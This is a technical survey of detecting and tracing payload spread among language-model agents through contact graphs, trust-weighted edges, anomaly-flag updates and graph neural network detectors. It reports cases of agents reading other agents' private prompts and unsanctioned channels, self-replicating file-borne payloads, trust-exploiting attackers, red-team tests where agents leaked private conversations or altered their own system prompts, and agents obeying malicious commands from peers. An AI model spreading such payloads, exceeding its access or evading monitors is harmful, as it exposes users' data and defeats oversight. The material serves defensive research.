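In AgentGraph, a language model extracts the graph from the trace, and each node and edge links back to the lines that support it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares graphs built by language models with those that fixed rules produce from raw logs. Fixed rules are better for establishing contacts because they always produce the same graph from the same log. A model may find influence that the rules miss, but it may also add a false edge, and it is exposed to any payload in the logs. It is safer to label the model's edges as inferred and keep them separate from logged reads.

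In Destefanis and Aste's coding teams, the intended and observed graphs differed in both directions. The researchers told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator, which might be expected to make it a hub. In teams of eight, they looked for channels that carried much more than an even share of an agent's messages, and found none among 1,170 channels on one task and two among 1,077 on the other.

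Agents also made contacts that nobody had planned. Through the file tools alone, they opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs, the team's message log in 52 and files from a different run in 18. Reading files from a different run could carry a payload between teams that no designer had connected. An unsanctioned message board, like the one that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, would likewise appear only in the observed graph.

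An operator also cannot reuse an old graph. When Destefanis and Aste ran one configuration in two batches with the same prompts and model, the teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other.

### A contact network and its transmission trees

*Share-Borne AI Virus* contains the most complete example of such an analysis so far. The researchers simulated three communities of 30 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and ran every community once with each of four language models, for 12 runs in total. The assistants could not message each other and could affect one another only through files that their users asked them to read, write or edit. Each run began with three infected files, each held by a different assistant.

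The researchers added an edge from one agent to another whenever the second read a file version that the first had written. The 12 networks had 1,299 edges in total, an average of about 108 per network out of a possible 870. The researchers dated an agent's infection to the first time step at which it stored the payload in memory or wrote an infected file.

They then assigned each infected agent a parent by taking the last file it had read before its infection that either came from an already infected agent or was one of the three starting files. Since no agent has more than one parent, the links form transmission trees. All the infections that descend from one starting file make up its lineage.

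This rule uses the timing of a read and the file's author, but does not check the file's content. Suppose D and E are already infected, and F reads a file by D at step 4, reads one by E at step 6, and stores the payload at step 7. The rule makes E the parent of F in the tree, which is wrong if D's file led F to store the payload.

The researchers could check 24 links for which a language-model judge had examined the file, and in 23 of them the file carried the payload. The sample is small, so this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79 to nearly 100 per cent. The check also cannot show which of two infected files infected an agent that had read both. Such cases were probably uncommon here, because 256 of the 286 infected agents that had not held a starting file had read no file judged infected before the one that infected them.

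Counting each agent's children in the trees gives the reproduction number R:

| Model | R, infected by step 15 | Number of agents | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 19 | 0.94 | above 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 25 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 30 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 29 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

R fell below 1 for every model, mainly because few uninfected agents remained. Agents that became infected later also had less time to infect others before the run ended. The early value for Kimi-K2.6 was high in large part because one agent infected 19 others. Without that agent, the value would be about 1.4.

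The dispersion parameter $k$ describes how unevenly infected agents contribute to the spread. The researchers fitted a negative binomial distribution to the number of agents that each infected agent went on to infect. Under this distribution, the share that infect nobody is

$$P(0) = \left(1+\frac{R}{k}\right)^{-k}.$$

If R is 1.5, the share of agents that infect no others is 22 per cent when $k$ is very large and 54 per cent when $k$ is 0.4. A small $k$ therefore means that most agents infect few others or none, while a few infect many.

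Across all 12 runs, 53 per cent of the 318 infected agents infected no others, and the top 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Late infections explain only part of this unevenness, since the figures were still 43 and 62 per cent among agents infected by step 30. GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception, as none of its agents infected more than three others.

Much of the concentration came from individual files. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a file that an agent wrote at step 5 directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps. Including the later infections that followed from these, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. A graph of agents alone would show the agent that wrote the file infecting others long after it last touched the file.

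Files also allowed lineages to stall and resume. In one run with GPT-OSS-120B, a lineage infected no agents for 23 steps and then infected five more. In a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, the first agent to read a starting file did not adopt the payload, but three others later adopted it after reading the same file. Those three and the agents downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. While a lineage's files remain in use, a period without new infections, or an agent that does not adopt the payload, is therefore weak evidence that the lineage has ended.

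### Network position and outbreak size

In the 12 runs, an agent's position in the graph affected when it was exposed to a payload, but apparently not whether it then adopted the payload. Agents with more readers became infected earlier in 11 of the runs, but the simulated schedule also gave these agents earlier turns, and the time of an agent's first turn almost determined when it became infected (correlation 0.96). Among agents with at least five turns, 93 per cent of the well-connected ones and 92 per cent of the others eventually became infected.

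The comparison is limited because 318 of the 360 agents were eventually infected, which left little room for position to affect which agents were infected. Position did affect onward spread, since the three agents that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run. An operator can therefore reasonably use the number of readers to decide whose files to screen first, but not to decide which exposed agents are infected.

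The graph can also separate agents that resisted the payload from agents that never encountered it. Of the 42 agents that stayed clean, 17 had read at least one file judged infected, and 15 of these ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The other 25 had read no file judged infected, although eight of them had read files that the judge never examined.

Predicting the size of an outbreak from the graph worked no better. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also covers 36 smaller simulations with 3 to 12 agents each, and reports how the share of infected agents correlated with nine measures, including density, clustering, the average number of sharing partners and the number of readers per file. When results from the four models were pooled, every correlation was between −0.05 and 0.07. Some correlations were larger for single models, but they differed in direction, with the payload spreading further in better-connected groups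 when the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B and less far when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Structure may still matter in other settings. Every sharing network here was a connected random graph of similar density, and in every simulation the payload had a time-respecting path to all the agents. None of the networks had a bottleneck that could stop an outbreak. One infected file was also usually enough to infect its reader, so clustering could add little. Clustering made a large difference in the belief experiments of Banerjee and Moghaddas, where agents responded to repeated endorsement.

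Differences between models had a larger effect. On average, the payload reached 38 per cent of agents with GPT-5.6 Luna, 47 per cent with Kimi-K2.6, 85 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B and 98 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers separated the chance that a clean agent next reads an infected file from the chance that it then adopts the payload. The first ranged from 18 to 55 per cent across models and the second from 69 to 100 per cent. An operator can estimate both from a graph with file nodes if somebody has checked the files' content.

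### Limits of the measurements

A chain of infections may seem to end only because the records stop. In the smaller simulations, the researchers treated a chain as cut short if every agent was infected or if the run ended within three steps of the chain's latest advance. That applied to 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient's outcome is known. After the correction, 85 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chains were still going at the seventh hop. An operator who examines an infection tree soon after an outbreak has the same problem with its newest branches.

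The judge recorded whether the agent wrote the payload during the current interaction, so it marked memories clean even if they still held a payload from an earlier one. In a sample of 54 memories marked clean, 14 contained the whole payload. An investigator who treated these labels as each node's current state would miss those infections.

The estimates of R are based on three runs per model and 19 to 30 early infections each. The workflows were synthetic, and the researchers designed the larger ones so that outbreaks would neither die out nor saturate trivially, which makes an early R above 1 less surprising. The simulations measure time in scheduled steps, so the median generation interval of 10 steps mostly reflects how often agents got a turn and cannot be converted to hours.

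The main experiments also prevented the payload from degrading between hops. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that protection, the payload and its instruction to spread took hold in only 21 per cent of agents. Most of the loss occurred when infected agents left the payload out of the files they wrote.

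## Weighting edges by trust and by anomaly flags

An interaction graph shows which agents could have infected which others. In a busy system, that soon includes most agents, so an operator who can inspect only a few has to decide where to look first. To decide, the operator can use edge weights, which are estimates of how likely a behaviour or payload is to spread along each edge. A weight can be computed from how many messages one agent reads from another and how much it relies on that agent, then updated when monitoring software flags either one. Neural networks can also learn weights from labelled outbreaks, but a short formula is easier to check by hand.

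### Trust as influence and trust as reputation

"Trust" can mean influence or reputation, and the two affect detection in opposite ways. If agent B relies on agent A, B is more likely to do what A asks, so a payload that A carries is more likely to infect B. But people also call A trusted when it has a good record, and they then presume that A is clean. Reputation is a property of a node, while influence is a property of an edge, since B may rely on A while C ignores it.

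In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how trust affects what one agent discloses to another. One agent held sensitive data, and another asked for help with a task that needed only part of it, such as a team's total payroll. The researchers set the holder's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and collected 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios. Higher trust made the tasks more likely to succeed, but it also led the holder to disclose more than the task required. The trust setting also adjusted how strictly the holder refused requests, so this result is partly built in. The study supports giving edges more weight when trust is higher, but it does not supply the weights because it did not measure whether agents adopt a payload.

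Agents may also trust other agents more than they trust people. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested carried out malicious commands when another agent sent them, including models that refused the same commands from human users. Newer models may behave differently, but an operator should not assume that an agent is as cautious with other agents as it is with users.

### The weight of an edge

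Let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the chance that one message from an infected agent infects a reader that relies on the writer completely. Let $t$, between 0 and 1, be the reader's actual reliance on that writer. One message then infects the reader with probability $bt$. Putting $bt$ in place of $p$ in the cascade formula from the six-agent example gives the weight of an edge with $n$ messages:

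$$w = 1-(1-bt)^n.$$

Only messages that the writer produced after its own infection count towards $n$.

Suppose an inspection has confirmed that A is infected, and take $b = 0.1$. B read eight messages from A and relies on it heavily ($t = 0.9$), while C read two and relies on it less ($t = 0.5$). Then

$$w_{AB} = 1-0.91^8 \approx 0.53, \qquad w_{AC} = 1-0.95^2 \approx 0.10.$$

The formula assumes that each further message from the same writer adds to the risk, so it overstates the weight of an edge that carries many messages when a payload needs endorsement from several different agents.

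Reputation belongs in a separate quantity, $q$, the probability that the writer is infected. The chance that A has infected B is $qw$. Before anyone suspects A, its good record might justify a $q$ of 0.02, which makes $qw$ about 0.01. Once the inspection shows that A is infected, $q$ is 1 and the good record no longer matters.

An operator who uses one score for both purposes will miss spread along the most trusted edges. Suppose a monitoring tool treats $t$ as a sign of safety and replaces it with $1-t$ in the formula. The edge from A to B then gets a weight of 0.08, while the edge from A to C still gets 0.10. The operator would check C first, although B is five times as likely to be infected. The error is worst where agents rely heavily on other agents with good records, which is how most teams would want their agents to work.

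### A defence that turned reputation into influence

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested what happens when a system tells agents to follow peers with good records. Groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, while one of them, the attacker, kept defending a wrong answer. The researchers described these discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use for the way people revise opinions in groups. In this model, agent $i$ holds a set of probabilities $x_i$ over the possible answers and revises it after each round $r$:

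$$x_i(r+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i x_i(r) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(r)\Big].$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's initial belief, $\gamma_i$ its attachment to that belief, $\alpha_i$ the weight it gives to its current opinion, and $w_{ij}$ the share of its attention to peers that goes to agent $j$. If the other agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs, a single attacker that never changes its opinion eventually converts every agent connected to it, however little attention they give it. If they keep some attachment, the group settles on a weighted average of everyone's initial beliefs.

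The researchers fitted the parameters afterwards to the beliefs that the agents reported. The agents did not do these calculations themselves. The model matched the reported beliefs well, with average $R^2$ values between 0.85 and 0.98 across six language models and two sets of questions. When they fitted only the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, $R^2$ was between 0.77 and 0.97. The fitted attention shares therefore usefully describe a discussion that has begun, but nobody measured them before it started.

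The model also predicts how much the attacker's position matters. Suppose six agents divide their attention equally, and each benign agent's final opinion gives a weight of 0.8 to its peers and 0.2 to its own initial belief. The attacker then contributes 83 per cent of the group's average final opinion at the hub of a star, 54 per cent in a fully connected group and 40 per cent at the edge of a star. In their experiments, Abedini and colleagues used questions that the benign agents all answered correctly without an attacker, and measured how often the attacker turned an initially correct agent to a wrong answer. This is a different measure, but the averages followed the same order, at 65, 33 and 24 per cent.

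If the other agents reduce the attacker's share of their attention from 20 to 5 per cent, its share of the final opinion in the fully connected group falls from 54 to 31 per cent. When the attacker is the hub, its share stays at 83 per cent, because the other agents hear from nobody else and so give it all their attention, however little they trust it. Attention shares that add up to 1 cannot express a reader's distrust of all its contacts, so $t$ should be on an absolute scale for tracing.

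The defence worked as follows. The system's owner asked every agent ten questions with known answers and set its trust value to the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent correct gave 0.64. The system then printed this value beside each message the agent sent and told readers to follow the peers with high values. In one version the values stayed fixed after the ten questions. In another, the owner went on updating them on a random fifth of the later questions. The percentages below are the attacker's success rates:

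| Model | No defence | Fixed trust, ordinary attacker | Fixed trust, attacker that first earned trust | Updated trust, attacker that first earned trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust values worked well against an ordinary attacker. An attacker that had answered the ten questions correctly did far better than with no defence, because the system directed the other agents to follow it. Updating the values undid much of the harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

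Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because their attacker knew which questions were tests. An infected agent would not need to know that, since it may have earned its good record honestly before the payload reached it.

### Flags as evidence

An anomaly flag is a signal from a monitor that an agent or message departs from what is expected. The monitoring framework of He and colleagues keeps the status of agents separate from the status of edges. An agent is anomalous if, for example, it uses a tool outside its permissions, and a message is anomalous if it changes a task's parameters without authority. A flag on an agent is evidence about whether that agent is infected, and a flag on a message about whether that contact carried the payload. If one suspicious message triggers both flags, an operator who counts both as evidence against the agent that wrote it is counting a single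 observation twice.

The strength of a flag as evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the flag on an infected agent divided by the chance of seeing it on a clean one. If a monitor flags 80 per cent of infected agents and 5 per cent of clean ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of $0.80/0.05 = 16$, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of $0.20/0.95 \approx 0.21$. To update an agent's probability of infection, the operator converts it into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. B's probability of 0.53 corresponds to odds of 1.13. A flag raises those odds to 18, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95.

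| Agent | From the edge with A | If flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

If the monitor does not flag B, B still has about a one-in-five chance of being infected, so the operator should not clear it on that basis alone.

Without the contact data, most flags are false alarms, because infection is rare. If 5 of 1,000 agents are infected, the monitor flags 4 of them and about 50 of the 995 clean ones, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged agents are infected. C's flag has the same likelihood ratio as any of these, but C's probability of infection reaches 63 per cent because it had read messages from a known carrier.

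The false-alarm rate should come from agents that encountered the payload without adopting it, because a monitor could easily flag them more often than agents that never saw it. If that rate is 20 per cent, the ratio drops from 16 to 4 and C's probability after a flag drops from 0.63 to 0.30.

An operator needs to know a detector's false-alarm rate as well as its published detection rate. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) scores messages using a language model's attention patterns, which reflect how the model relates the parts of a text. The method's detection rate stayed above 70 per cent even when three of four agents were malicious. A 70 per cent detection rate gives a likelihood ratio of 14 if the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, but only 3.5 if it is 20 per cent.

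### Passing evidence along the graph

A flag on one agent also changes the probabilities for its contacts. C read five messages from B as well as two from A. If C's reliance on B is 0.5, the edge from B to C has a weight of 0.23. Assuming B was infected before it wrote those messages, if it is infected at all, C's probability before any flags is

$$1-(1-0.10)(1-0.53\times 0.23) \approx 0.21.$$

If the monitor flags B, B's probability rises to 0.95 and C's to 0.29, even though nobody has observed anything new about C.

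A flag on one agent can also raise the probability that an agent upstream of it is infected. Suppose the monitor has not flagged B, which leaves B's probability of infection at 0.19, but then flags D. D read five messages from B and its reliance on B is 0.9, so the edge has a weight of 0.38. This example ignores D's one message from C and assumes that D had no other way to get the payload. If B is infected, the chance of a flag on D is $0.38 \times 0.80 + 0.62 \times 0.05 \approx 0.33$. If B is clean, it is 0.05. D's flag therefore multiplies the odds of B's infection by 6.6, which raises the probability from 0.19 to 0.61.

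*Decentralised, privacy-preserving Bayesian inference for mobile phone contact tracing* (2020) applies the same reasoning to coronavirus tests. If a person newly confirmed as infected had contact only with someone who had tested negative, the negative result may well have been false.

Belief propagation is an algorithm that makes these updates across a whole graph. Each node sends each neighbour a probability estimate based on all its evidence except what came from that neighbour, and the nodes repeat this until the probabilities settle. *Epidemic mitigation by statistical inference from contact tracing data* (2020) used it to estimate individual risk, and concluded that these estimates can improve digital contact tracing. The gain was clearest when an epidemic was too large for manual tracing but not yet large enough to make a lockdown unavoidable.

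*Effectiveness of probabilistic contact tracing in epidemic containment* (2023) uses the medical test's false-negative and false-positive rates to calculate each person's probability of infection, then tests everyone whose probability exceeds a threshold. With agents, the monitor's error rates replace the test's, and the threshold depends on the resources an inspection takes compared with the harm a missed infection does.

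### Evidence counted more than once

In the example with B and D, D's flag raised B's probability to 0.61, and D's own probability was then 0.55. A naive implementation might now use B's higher probability to raise D's to 0.83, counting the same flag twice. Belief propagation prevents this between two neighbours because the message from B to D excludes any evidence that came from D.

That safeguard is enough only if the graph has no loops. In the example network, B, C and D are all linked to one another, so D's evidence can pass to B, then to C, and back to D. Time stamps stop influence from running in a circle, but evidence still can, because B has both a direct route to D and a route through C, and evidence can travel along them in either direction.

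*Test allocation based on risk of infection* (2023) avoids this "cycling back" by calculating risk directly over paths of at most two contacts from a detected case, but this leaves out evidence from further away. In a small group, an operator can instead calculate the exact answer by having a computer weigh every combination of infected and clean agents against the evidence. With one confirmed case and five unresolved agents, there are 32 combinations. With 20 unresolved agents there are about a million, which is still manageable.

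Several monitors may also make the same mistake. If two monitors each have a likelihood ratio of 16 and err independently, flags from both raise C's probability from 0.10 to 0.97. If they run on the same language model and always agree, the second flag adds no information, and the probability should be 0.63. Missing flags can be overcounted in the same way. If neither of two independent monitors flags B, its probability falls to 0.05, but if both monitors miss the same payloads, it remains at 0.19.

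An operator can measure this overlap on agents whose state is already known. If both monitors together flag 70 per cent of infected agents and 3 per cent of clean ones, the joint ratio is about 23 and C's probability is 0.72. A monitor that reads the agents' messages also reads the payload, so it might become infected. He and colleagues assume that their monitor does not become infected.

Simpler methods mark as suspect every agent that has read something from a flagged one, so they also mark many clean agents. In the group of 1,000, the monitor flagged 54 agents, about 50 of them wrongly. If each flagged agent has ten readers, with no overlap, this rule marks 540 readers, about 500 of them because they read messages from a clean agent. With proper weights, a flagged agent with a 7 per cent chance of being infected adds only 3.5 percentage points to the risk of a reader on an edge with a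 weight of 0.5.

### Reputation ranking with EigenTrust

Some algorithms pass reputation along a graph instead of evidence of infection. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed one for networks in which strangers exchange files. Each participant, or peer, scores every other by the number of satisfactory downloads from it minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Negative scores count as zero, and each peer's scores are then divided by their sum. The algorithm gives more weight to the opinions of peers that are themselves well regarded, by repeating the step

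$$\mathbf{v} \leftarrow (1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{v} + a\,\mathbf{p}$$

until the values stop changing. Here $\mathbf{v}$ holds every peer's global trust value, $C$ is the matrix of scaled scores, $\mathbf{p}$ spreads some trust over a few peers that the designers vouch for, and $a$ is a constant below 1. Without the vouched-for peers, a group that praises only its own members could trap all the trust that reaches it. In simulations where 40 per cent of peers belonged to such a group, the share of bad downloads was about 87 per cent when peers chose sources at random and about 10 per cent when they chose by trust value.

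The result is a measure of reputation, so it could inform $q$ but not $t$. Even for $q$, it has weaknesses that matter in an outbreak. A peer with a bad record gets the same zero as a peer that nobody has dealt with. Malicious peers did the most damage when they supplied good files half the time, in which case 28 per cent of all downloads were bad. They needed fewer good uploads when helped by "spies", which supplied only good files but vouched for peers that supplied bad ones. With spies, 400 good uploads were enough to achieve 5,000 bad downloads, compared with more than 1,000 good uploads when malicious peers relied on mixing good files with bad.

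Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends out a virus once in every hundred requests. An infected agent that otherwise does good work has a similar record. If it has supplied 99 good files and one that carries a payload, it scores 98 and ranks above a clean agent that has supplied 90 good files and scores 90. Since a single file can infect many agents, as in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations, one bad file in a hundred may start an outbreak. Any direct evidence of exposure should therefore override a high rank.

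### Borrowed and captured trust on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in a forum, sent private messages and voted on one another's posts. The votes counted towards agents' reputation scores, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message asking it to disclose private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit limits on their actions. Each agent chose the next recipient itself, so the operator could not have predicted the route from a diagram of the system.

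In another test, researchers used one agent's reputation to damage another's by inducing the first to post a false claim that the second was behaving suspiciously. They also nudged a few other agents to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. An operator who treated these accusations as independent flags would have condemned an innocent agent. Suppose an accusation is twice as likely against an infected agent as against a clean one. Ten independent accusations multiply the odds of infection by 1,024, but ten repetitions of the same accusation multiply them only by 2. Logs of what each agent read can help, because an accuser that read the original post before commenting adds little or no independent evidence.

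The researchers also subverted the way agents check claims. Three accounts they controlled told each victim about the same fictitious audit, and each account named the other two as agents that could confirm it. Many victims complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and then sent back summaries of its private conversations with five other agents. Another added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. Some agents refused, on the grounds that agreement among their peers was not proof.

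On a graph, this attack looks like three separate writers that the victim trusts. Treating them as independent sources would overstate both the support for their claim and the number of infected agents. Microsoft Research recommends independence checks and measures against fake accounts. When weighting edges, the operator can merge accounts that appear to share an owner into one source.

In another test, an agent reworded the attacker's request in a friendlier tone and passed it on without any trace of the attacker. The target had never heard from the attacker and relied only on the intermediary. The chance of success along such a route is the product of its two edge weights, regardless of what the target would have thought of the attacker. With weights of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the chance is 0.3.

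Trust also changed during the tests. After one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, others echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. An operator who kept the old values of $t$ would have overestimated the risk on those edges. The tests are case studies and do not give success rates per contact that could be used to calculate weights.

### Which weights rest on measurements

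The number of messages, $n$, is as reliable as the logs it comes from. Researchers have measured rates that resemble the base rate $b$, but only for particular payloads and models. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured infections per meeting, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives adoptions per infected file read. A meeting can include many messages and a file may hold a complete payload, so neither rate can be used as the chance per message.

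The reliance $t$ is mostly an assumption. Xu and colleagues set its value themselves, and the attention shares from Abedini and colleagues are relative. The values of 0.9 and 0.5 in the examples above, the base rate of 0.1 and the monitor's error rates are all illustrative.

An operator can at least check how much the answer depends on such guesses. If $b$ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the weight of the edge from A to B drops from 0.53 to 0.31, and if $b$ is 0.2, it rises to 0.80. B stays ahead of C in every case, so the order of inspection doesn't change. But C's probability after a flag ranges from 0.45 to 0.79, so a rule that isolates any agent above 0.5 would isolate C under some values of $b$ but not others.

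The operator may be able to estimate $bt$ directly for a busy edge by having the writer mention a harmless new convention, such as a rule for naming files, and counting how often the reader adopts it after a single message. Agents may adopt a harmless rule more readily than a suspicious instruction, which would make the estimate too high for many payloads. The test also needs many repetitions, because 20 failures in a row are still compatible with a chance of adoption above 10 per cent per message.

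## Trained detectors that read the whole graph

The edge weights in the earlier examples came from a short formula and guessed values. A graph neural network (GNN) learns its values from past runs. It combines what each agent wrote with what that agent's contacts wrote, and outputs a probability that the agent is malicious or infected. Researchers have published a series of these detectors since 2025, and report large reductions in successful attacks for most of them. However, the tests are small, and it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from using the graph.

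### How a graph neural network scores an agent

A text-embedding model first turns each agent's messages into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The GNN then updates every agent's vector over several rounds, or layers. In a simple version, each round computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i^{(l-1)} + W_2 \sum_j a_{ij}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\Big),$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is agent $i$'s vector after $l$ rounds, $a_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s reading that comes from $j$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. After the last round, a classifier turns each vector into a probability.

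One round on the six-agent network can be worked by hand if a single number, $h$, replaces each agent's vector. At the start, $h$ measures how closely an agent's own messages resemble an attack. The agent's new $h$ is half its old $h$ plus half the average $h$ of the agents it reads, weighted by message count. A reads nobody, so its $h$ stays the same. The classifier is $p = 1/(1+e^{5-10h})$, and all the values are illustrative.

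| Agent | Own messages | Average of agents it reads | After one round | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

B's probability triples because B reads only A. E's probability halves because E reads only C, whose messages look fairly clean. Lowering E's probability helps if E merely has an unusual writing style, but it is a mistake if C relayed a payload in innocuous wording. Training is supposed to minimise such mistakes by adjusting how much weight the detector gives to an agent's own messages and to those of its contacts.

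In a second round, E would take in C's updated number, which already includes information from A and B. A network with two rounds therefore covers contacts up to two steps upstream. This version passes information only from writers to readers, so a suspicious message from D would not raise B's score. To change that, a designer would have to add edges in the reverse direction.

### G-Safeguard and the agents it leaves infected

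Most later work starts from *G-Safeguard* (2025). It represents a conversation as an utterance graph, in which each node holds what an agent wrote and each edge holds the messages between two agents. It trains a GNN on runs with planted attackers, so the correct labels are known. When the detector flags an agent, the system cuts edges to stop the spread, mainly the agent's outgoing ones, according to *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

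The labels cover only the original attackers. Suppose the system flags A in the six-agent network after A has converted B. Cutting A's edges removes ten messages from the next period, but B still sends ten to C and D. Cutting edges also disrupts legitimate work. If the system wrongly flagged C, E would lose its only source of messages.

### A separate class for infected agents

In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to distinguish attackers from the agents they infect. They first tested whether the distinction matters by activating attackers for a single round. After three rounds, attack success was 11 per cent higher for poisoned memories and 30 per cent higher for malicious tools when the defence dealt only with attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents.

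The researchers count an agent as infected if nobody attacked it directly, its initial answer was sound and its later answer is what the attacker wanted. Because this criterion depends on the agent's answers, it would miss an agent that relays a payload without changing its own answer.

An agent's messages should change once it is converted, so the detector's features describe change over time. For each agent, the detector joins three vectors: the embedding of the latest message, the difference between that embedding and the previous one, and the average embedding over all turns so far. It does the same for the messages on each edge. The first turn has no previous message, so the detector uses the latest embedding for all three vectors. The GNN has one shared layer followed by separate branches for early and late turns, because an outbreak looks different at different stages. Each branch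 outputs the probability $P_{\text{atk}}$ that the agent is an attacker and the probability $P_{\text{inf}}$ that it is infected.

Zhou and colleagues then add a rule about structure. If infection spreads only between agents, every infected agent must have a neighbour that is an attacker or infected, and a chain of such agents must lead back to an attacker. During training, they penalise predictions that break this rule, using the average over agents and turns of

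$$P_{i,\text{inf}}\,\Big(1-\max_{j} P_{j,\text{atk}}\Big)^2\Big(1-\max_{j} P_{j,\text{inf}}\Big)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over agent $i$'s neighbours. Take an agent with $P_{\text{inf}} = 0.8$ whose neighbours' highest probabilities are 0.1 for attacker and 0.2 for infected. The penalty is $0.8 \times 0.81 \times 0.64 \approx 0.41$. If one neighbour is an attacker with probability 0.9, the penalty drops to about 0.005.

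A similar check runs when the detector is in use. The software keeps a running average of each agent's $P_{\text{inf}}$, giving the newest value a weight of 0.3, and counts a rise of 0.05 or more in this average as a warning. A new value must therefore exceed the old average by about 17 percentage points to trigger a warning. Sometimes the detector marks an agent as infected but none of its neighbours as attackers or infected. The software then clears the agent if the nearest known attacker is more than two steps away and the agent's average is not rising. Otherwise it marks the most suspicious neighbour, on the assumption that the detector missed one. It also marks a suspicious neighbour if the average for an apparently clean agent rises.

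Suppose the detector marks A as an attacker and E as infected, and no other agents. E reads only C, and A is two steps away, so the software keeps the mark on E and also marks C. This would be useful in the earlier outbreak, where C relayed the instruction without storing it or acting on it. But if the detector had missed A, and E's average had been steady, the software would have cleared E. The rule is also wrong whenever a payload comes from outside the graph, such as from a web page or a file that nobody logged.

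In the repair step, the system replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including its role, memory and tools, and leaves the edges in place. It keeps infected agents but has a language model remove malicious content from their replies, in the hope that sound messages will help them recover in later rounds.

The main tests used random networks, and others used chains, trees and stars. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. The percentages below are the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious output after three rounds, for random networks and GPT-4o-mini:

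| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard also matched or beat the five other defences tested, which include an extra agent that reviews messages and a system of access controls. With Qwen3-235B, the access controls did better against malicious tools, with attack success of 0.3 per cent compared with 3.7 for INFA-Guard. Without retraining, INFA-Guard reduced attack success from 20.9 to 9.1 per cent in groups of 20 agents and from 17.3 to 9.2 per cent in groups of 50.

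These percentages measure attack success, not detection. They count an agent's honest mistakes as successful attacks, and a good repair step can lower them even if the detector is poor. GPT-4o rewrites the replies. It is stronger than the agents' own GPT-4o-mini and is prompted to give the correct answer, so some of the advantage over G-Safeguard may come from GPT-4o answering the questions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the repair strategy, attack success rose to 12.9 per cent, the largest change from removing any component. They do not report how many clean agents the detector flagged, so an operator cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for its flags.

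### Following a payload over several rounds

PropGuard, the method of Yan and colleagues, gives each agent a separate node for every round, so six agents over three rounds make 18 nodes. One kind of edge connects an agent's node to its own node in the next round and represents what the agent carries over. Another connects the node of an agent that writes a message to the next-round node of an agent that uses it. As in the earlier graph with a node for every action, edges lead only forward in time.

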